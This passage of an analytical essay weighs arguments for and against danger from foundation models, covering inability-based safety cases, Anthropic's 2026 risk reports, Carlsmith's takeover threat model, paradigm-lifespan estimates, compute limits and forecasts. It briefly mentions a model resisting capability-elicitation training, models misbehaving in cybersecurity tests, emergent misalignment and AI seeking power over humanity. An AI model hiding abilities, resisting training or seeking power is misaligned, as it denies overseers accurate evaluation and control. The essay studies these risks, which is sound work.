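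The testers then do the proxy task themselves, finetune the model on records of how they did it, and test it again. Clymer and colleagues consider a failure after this training strong evidence of inability. They give less weight to a failure after reinforcement learning, which reinforces successes but doesn't directly encourage a model to explore intelligently. Finetuning can still miss an ability if the demonstrations are too few or too similar, or if the model would have succeeded by a method the demonstrators didn't use. Clymer and colleagues add that a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training.

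The method also requires someone who can demonstrate the task, which is a problem with the most capable models. No one could have shown Claude Mythos Preview how to find the hidden symmetry in HAWK, since no one had found it.

Testers also have to be about as good as attackers at thinking of strategies, and Clymer and colleagues doubt that testers will discover the best scaffold for any given task. A developer should therefore demonstrate a margin of safety by showing that the model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task. GPT-2 has such a margin. A newer model that narrowly fails may succeed with a better scaffold. If the developer has kept the weights secure, it can watch for better scaffolds and withdraw the model when one appears. A developer that has published the weights can't withdraw the model, so its margin has to cover scaffolds that nobody has invented yet.

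*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute now called the AI Security Institute, applies this reasoning to cyberattacks. Its top claim is that a model's hacking abilities pose no unacceptable risk. The template breaks this claim down by the ways harm could occur, derives proxy tasks for each, specifies how testers should run them, and attaches the results. Developers were already running such tests, but the template requires them to write down why a given result would mean the model was safe, so that readers can dispute a particular step.

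The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* said that developers could use it for some of the systems of the time. They could hardly use it for Astra, which OpenAI itself rates as Critical for cybersecurity. However, this doesn't complete the case for danger, because the template's proxy tasks are only supposed to be necessary for an attack. A model may pass all of them and still fail at something the testers left out.

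Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as potentially strong but poorly suited to more capable systems, because a system that could automate half of all mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise says that once models cross the thresholds, developers must instead argue that nobody will be able to use the dangerous abilities to cause unacceptable harm.

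Even a perfect safety case of this kind covers one model in one setting for a limited time. It could support the claim that today's models are safe, but not that finetuning and scaffolding foundation models is safe at every scale.

The safety case format also makes developers more likely to leave out threats they haven't thought of, and an evaluator may not notice the gap. Clymer and colleagues cite an inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft that proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which focus on what could go wrong. They suggest that independent experts write a risk case and that the evaluator decide between it and the developer's safety case, as in a trial.

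### What Anthropic still claimed its models couldn't do in 2026

Anthropic's reports show how the evidence for an argument from inability can gradually run out. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research in important fields such as AI. But the model had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so they could no longer support the claim, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 participants thought that better scaffolding and tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic described a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult".

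Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, up to 17 per cent of its staff could have disagreed (the 95 per cent upper bound). METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR wrote that, on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. That absence is also a negative result, but from a much larger test, since many people were using the model by then.

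In April, Anthropic called the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August it had a stronger model for internal use, known only as Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements.

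One new test, CoBench, still shows differences between models. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models taking it must find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. It excludes problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 and Model 2 scored 62.8. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff entirely would score about 85. The gap between Model 2's score and 85 is the kind of safety margin that Clymer and colleagues recommend, but two or three more improvements as large as Model 2's would close it.

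Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which defines what its models had to be unable to do. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop such weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report applies it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and says that Anthropic's models may already give significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

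There is a reason for the change, since even a textbook helps, and a threshold that everything crosses is useless. But the new wording weakens another part of the safety argument. It is easier to show that a model can't replace an expert than that it can't help one, but harder to show that every route to a new weapon requires replacing one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 asserts that rare expert talent is the limiting factor. That may be true for a group with no experts, but Anthropic's description of the threat in February included teams with expert support, which might need only help. Mowshowitz similarly worries that the new threshold covers only one way of developing a weapon.

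In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, so its safety argument for such weapons now depends on safeguards rather than the model's inability. It still judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the experts needed for novel weapons. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", after companies disclosed incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

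A developer that rates the risk low may be relying on filters, the model's good behaviour, or the difficulty of hiding a plan. Each could fail even if the model's abilities stayed the same, so people misread these ratings when they cite them as evidence that the models are too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI was more cautious about negative tests in August. It slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities, though it hadn't shown that the model had them.

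### How good are the arguments for safety?

The table grades five common arguments by the premises they would have to establish.

| Argument | Does every route require what is missing? | Is the present recipe unable to supply it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models have a short memory | No, because advice on one step of an attack needs little memory | No, because long prompts and saved notes supply it | Fails |
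| Models learn only from text | No, because a cyberattack needs little grasp of the physical world | Partly, because robots lag although models also train on images | Weak |
| Models have fixed weights | No, though a long struggle for control might | Possibly, but the decisive experiment hasn't been run | Good on one route |
| Models have no aims of their own | No, because a user can supply the aim | For base models, but doubtful after finetuning | Weak |
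| Society adopts technology slowly | Doesn't apply, because the argument isn't about a missing ability | Doesn't apply | Fair, as a reply to the case for danger |

None of the first four arguments covers every route to catastrophe, mainly because of misuse. An attacker can supply the aims, physical action and memory of past events that a model may lack. A sceptic could make a narrower claim, such as that models built with current methods won't take control from people on their own initiative. A model's lack of aims and its fixed weights would matter a great deal to that claim.

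The best argument for safety is based on models' fixed weights, because Steven Byrnes gives a mechanism for it. A list of current models' mistakes is weak evidence about larger models, whereas his reasoning about layers and unchanging weights is supposed to apply at any practical scale and in any scaffold. To make the argument convincing, someone would have to run his linear algebra experiment on models of several sizes and find that the larger ones do no better than the smaller ones, even with good scaffolds and finetuning. One model's failure would be as inconclusive as any other negative test. Even if the argument succeeded, developers could make it irrelevant by adding a method for updating the weights.

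The argument from missing aims must hold for every kind of finetuning, which is especially hard to show. Cohen and Hutter defend only systems trained to imitate people, and exclude reinforcement learning. In the emergent misalignment experiment, training on insecure code worsened a model's behaviour in general. It didn't produce a lasting aim, but the result makes it hard to maintain that no finetuning could, especially if someone tried to produce one.

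The fact that models learn from text is a slightly stronger argument against the risk of loss of control than against the risk of misuse. But the argument then depends on robots continuing to perform poorly and people remaining hard to persuade, and neither follows from the fact that models learn from text.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption is of a different kind, because they can accept that a model is able to do great harm and still argue that defences will hold. Their reasoning is fairly strong for harms that would require many organisations to hand over important decisions to AI, since those organisations can stop doing so. It is much weaker for an attack by one small group.

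### How good are the arguments for danger?

Extrapolating a trend supports the claim that a future system could do more than present ones. If Astra finishes tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, and the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, then in roughly 20 months models will finish tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, about a working year. With a doubling time of seven months, reaching that length would take a little over three years.

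But the ability to complete a year-long software project isn't catastrophic in itself. Someone who uses the trend to argue for danger has to name the step of an attack or a takeover that would become possible, and explain why the inability to do that step is what now prevents it. In biology, models improved enormously on written questions, while novices who used them in the laboratory gained little. The horizon is also the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured on tasks with clear instructions. The trend is fairly good evidence about ability in software, weaker evidence about ability elsewhere, and no evidence about who would use the system or whether defences would fail.

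Detailed threat models are meant to cover the whole argument for danger. The best known is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2021 estimated the risk that AI systems would seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He divided the scenario into six claims and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% |
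| They have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to make than ones that do but seem good enough to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This goes on until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5 per cent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

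Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier claims are true. Critics point out that people find this hard. Someone estimating the fifth probability has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done enormous damage, but may instead picture something like the present and choose a number that is too low. With enough steps, this error can make almost any scenario look improbable. Leaving out a step, such as whether people notice the early damage and shut the systems down, makes the final probability too high.

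Small changes to the numbers also change the total a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives a total of about 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten points gives about 2 per cent. Few people could say why they chose 40 per cent for one of these claims and not 50. The estimate is good evidence that a thoughtful person could find the risk serious, but it gives little support to any particular figure.

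Carlsmith's argument still meets the standard better than a trend does, because it covers what systems could do, why people would use them, and whether anyone would stop them. It also shows where new evidence matters. If someone raises the first two probabilities to 95 per cent because of the agents that companies already sell, and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the overall estimate rises to about 9 per cent.

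Carlsmith's result needs two adjustments before it can be applied to foundation models. He considered only AI systems that seek power, so misuse would add to the total. He also considered advanced AI of any kind, so an argument that foundation models with finetuning and scaffolding are dangerous must multiply his estimate by the probability that the systems in his scenario are built that way. If that probability were 70 per cent, for instance, his original estimate would fall to 3.6 per cent. People who disagree about new architectures are arguing about this probability, which can't be derived from his calculation.

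## Can either argument hold for several decades?

Carlsmith's estimate covered the 49 years to 2070, and the critic in the 2022 exchange accepted that someone might make a principled case for the safety of foundation models over the next 50 years. Over a period that long, even a small yearly risk adds up, and it is doubtful that anyone will still be building foundation models the way they do now.

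### A small risk, fifty times over

Suppose nobody has yet built a dangerous system with the present recipe, and the chance that someone does so in any given year is p. The chance that it happens within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, that is about 10 per cent over ten years and about 39 per cent over 50. A sceptic who claims the 50-year chance is below 5 per cent has to defend a yearly chance of at most about 0.1 per cent.

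Some well-known figures imply yearly chances about this low. Carlsmith's original 5 per cent is roughly 0.1 per cent a year, and the sceptical post of 2022, which gave AGI less than a 10 per cent chance within 50 years, implied at most 0.2 per cent a year. One way to test whether such a long-run figure is plausible is to ask whether one in a thousand also sounds right for next year.

A safe record can't justify a figure that low. Six years have passed since GPT-3 without a catastrophe, but that is compatible with a yearly chance as high as 39 per cent (the 95 per cent upper bound). Bringing that bound down to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. The early years also involved much weaker models, so they are a poor guide to the later ones.

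Engineers can defend very low failure rates for a reactor because they have tested its parts and know how each one fails. The nearest equivalent for foundation models would be an argument that some limit makes the recipe harmless at any scale. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that such a limit exists and puts the risk at 1 per cent a year if it doesn't. The chance of catastrophe over 50 years is then a tenth of 39 per cent, or about 4 per cent, which just meets the target. If the yearly risk without the limit is 5 per cent, the 50-year chance rises to about 9 per cent, close to the full 10 per cent chance that no limit exists. Over 50 years, the answer therefore depends mostly on how sure we can be that the limit is real. Byrnes's argument about fixed weights is the best candidate, but it does little to rule out misuse, so it can't support 90 per cent confidence that the recipe is harmless.

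A sceptic could rely on defences instead, but people would have to maintain them for 50 years against models that keep changing. The narrower question of whether the models of 2026 are dangerous also stays open, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can still run it in 2050 with whatever scaffolds exist by then. Defences may have improved by then too.

The formula assumes the same risk every year, which is certainly wrong. The risk should be higher in years when models improve quickly and lower when they stall. The formula also assumes that developers keep using the recipe.

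### How long will the recipe last?

Scott Alexander replied to people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how big it would have to be.

Alexander describes the history of AI as a family tree. Neural networks date to the 1950s, networks with several layers to 1967, modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017. He thinks AGI will almost certainly descend from the older advances, since the brain is a neural network. LeCun expects it to come from a branch of deep learning other than the transformer, and Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. So the question is how long we should expect to wait for another advance as large as deep learning or the transformer.

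His answer uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a while will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally large advance within nine more years, and a 25 per cent chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, he gets a 25 per cent chance within about five years. He points out that people who expect language models to reach AGI expect it at roughly the same time.

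These numbers come from a formula. Suppose a paradigm has lasted T years, and today is equally likely to be any point in its total lifespan. The paradigm will end within t more years if at least T/(T + t) of its lifespan has already passed. The probability of this is 1 − T/(T + t), or t/(T + t). With T = 9, the formula gives 3/12, or 25 per cent, for the next three years and 50/59, or about 85 per cent, for the next 50.

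The argument's weak point is its assumption that we are observing the transformer at a random moment, when we are in an investment boom that might hasten its replacement or entrench it. The answer also depends heavily on what counts as the paradigm. The formula gives a 60 per cent chance of an equal advance within three years if the paradigm is reasoning training, which Alexander dates to 2024, but only 4 per cent if it is neural networks as a whole, which are about 70 years old.

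Alexander's own list includes a very long wait. In 1976, nine years after his date for multi-layer networks, the formula would have given the same 25 per cent chance of an equal advance within three years, but the next landmark on the list came 34 years later. The formula allows about a one-in-five chance of waiting at least that long, so this case doesn't refute it, but it does show how little the formula rules out.

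He raises two objections to his own argument. New ideas may get harder to find, but he expects the growing number of researchers, and eventually AI systems, to more than make up for this. A new method may also take years to scale up, as the transformer did before ChatGPT, but he replies that the chips now exist. Both replies are reasonable. However, he moves too quickly from "an advance as large as the transformer" to "the advance that AGI needs". If the next big advance has only a one-in-three chance of being the right one, his 25 per cent falls to about 8 per cent.

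The essay ends with an argument that is hard to reconcile with Lindy's law. Alexander thinks that leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better, and that if progress stops, they will spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have. If so, the date of the switch depends on when scaling stops working and very little on the transformer's age. The "few months" is also a guess, since it's possible that none of those proposals will work.

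So 85 per cent is too fragile to use as a forecast. It also overstates the chance that the recipe itself will disappear, because on the broad reading a new kind of network would still belong to the recipe if developers pretrained it on broad data and then finetuned it. But it would take a strange argument to bring the chance of replacement within 50 years near zero.

The recipe's limited life affects both arguments. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of producing a dangerous system in each year that it is used. Over 50 years of use, the total chance would be 39 per cent. If its remaining life follows the formula, developers will use it for only about 17 of those years on average, and the chance falls to about 14 per cent. But if its replacement carried the same yearly risk, the public would still face the original 39 per cent. People who argue for danger face a trade-off, because allowing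 more time makes a catastrophe more likely but makes the present recipe less likely to be responsible.

### Can computing power keep growing this fast?

Many arguments for danger extrapolate the growth of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Some of its evidence suggests that growth is still slowing, but the change isn't statistically significant. At 2.5-fold a year, the capacity added each quarter would grow about 9,500-fold in a decade.

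It is hard to see who would pay for 2.5 times as much new computing capacity every year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts spending on AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. Chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to grow about 1.9-fold annually. At that rate, yearly spending would match today's world economy in about seven years and exceed it several times over in ten. If yearly spending instead rose tenfold over the decade, to a still enormous $10 trillion, the capacity added each year would grow about 140-fold.

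The leading companies have grown faster than the industry as a whole partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that can't last either. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power between them and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five, and from then on they can grow little faster than the total supply. Epoch AI concludes that the pace can continue only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Anyone who extends the trend through the 2030s to show that AI will transform the world is therefore assuming the conclusion.

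Electricity sets a similar limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites draw about a gigawatt. Ten more years at this pace, or twelve doublings, would bring one site to about 4,000 gigawatts, more than the world's power stations now produce on average. A site of more than a gigawatt also typically takes several years to build, and Epoch AI gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion.

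Data is the least certain of the limits. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, estimated that public text written by people would last until at least 2027. Developers can also use models to generate training data, and reasoning training has made such data more useful. Generated data works best where software can check the result, so a shortage of human text might hurt most in the subjects where models are already weakest.

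Progress could still continue for years. According to the same study, scaling will probably continue until 2030, with training clusters costing more than $100 billion, and the electricity could come from solar power, batteries and off-grid gas, with training spread over several sites. Even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips for years, and the chips would keep improving. Efficiency gains can also let the same hardware do more. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

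The essay *Slowdown After 2028* uses these limits to argue for long timelines. It says that funding can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then, and that developers would need until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pretraining. It suggests that the crucial abilities could take decades to arrive if the models of 2030 still lack them and reasoning training mostly brings out what base models can already do.

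Even so, a slowdown wouldn't bring the risk down to a tenth of a per cent a year. Suppose the danger begins once computing power has multiplied by some unknown factor. If a given increase takes 20 years instead of ten, the yearly risk falls by about half. A risk of 1 per cent a year would become 0.5 per cent, which still adds up to 22 per cent over 50 years. Much of the risk would also come in the next few years, while growth was fastest.

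### What do informed people expect?

The survey that sceptics cite most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scholarly societies. In it, 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. According to The Decoder, the survey had 475 respondents, 67 per cent from academia and 53 per cent from North America. The project ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so the answers are about two years old and predate nearly all the results that make the question urgent now.

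The wording is ambiguous. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, and "scaling up" might or might not include reasoning training and scaffolding. "Unlikely" might mean 2 per cent to one person and 30 per cent to another. A respondent who meant 20 per cent would be a sceptic about AGI, but would still give it four times the 5 per cent limit for a 50-year assurance of safety.

A small group of forecasters who follow the leading companies closely expect something very different, though they were not chosen to represent the field. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives new forecasts for the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. All the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers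 alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, the model predicted a superhuman researcher by about February 2027. This method is fragile because it relies on rare runs of a model that had just failed, and the group hasn't established why it failed. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

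The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot in a single year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Three months later, they changed their timelines drastically. They deserve credit for revising in public, but forecasts that move this much in a quarter are a weak basis for any claim about 2076, whether reassuring or alarming. One of Epoch AI's forecasters said "my forecasting fails" about 2040, which is 36 years earlier.

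Opinions about AGI and opinions about catastrophe are also easy to confuse. The table gives what each forecast is actually about.

| Forecast | Date | What it is about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021 | AI systems that seek power permanently disempower humanity by 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% |
| AAAI survey | March 2025 | Scaling current approaches yields AGI | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
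| Byrnes, *Foom & Doom 1* | June 2025 | AGI arrives, through a different paradigm | "probably 5–25 years" |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher | November 2026 | AI systems take over | Possible within 6 to 12 months |

The last forecast comes from *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reports that Christiano wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. Of the five forecasts, only Christiano's and Carlsmith's are about a catastrophe, and neither specifies how developers would build the systems involved.

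Almost any view about AGI is consistent with almost any view about danger. Byrnes doesn't expect language models ever to reach superintelligence, yet he thinks AI will probably destroy humanity. Lifland and colleagues expect extremely capable AI very soon, but they assume in their figures that nobody deliberately slows development, and they want companies to slow it. If companies do, the dates may be wrong even though the reasoning was sound.

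The survey's respondents didn't say that present methods are safe, either. AAAI (2025) says in a chapter on ethics and safety that AI-driven cybercrime and autonomous weapons need immediate attention, and that the field lacks the technical and regulatory means to deal with AI's risks.
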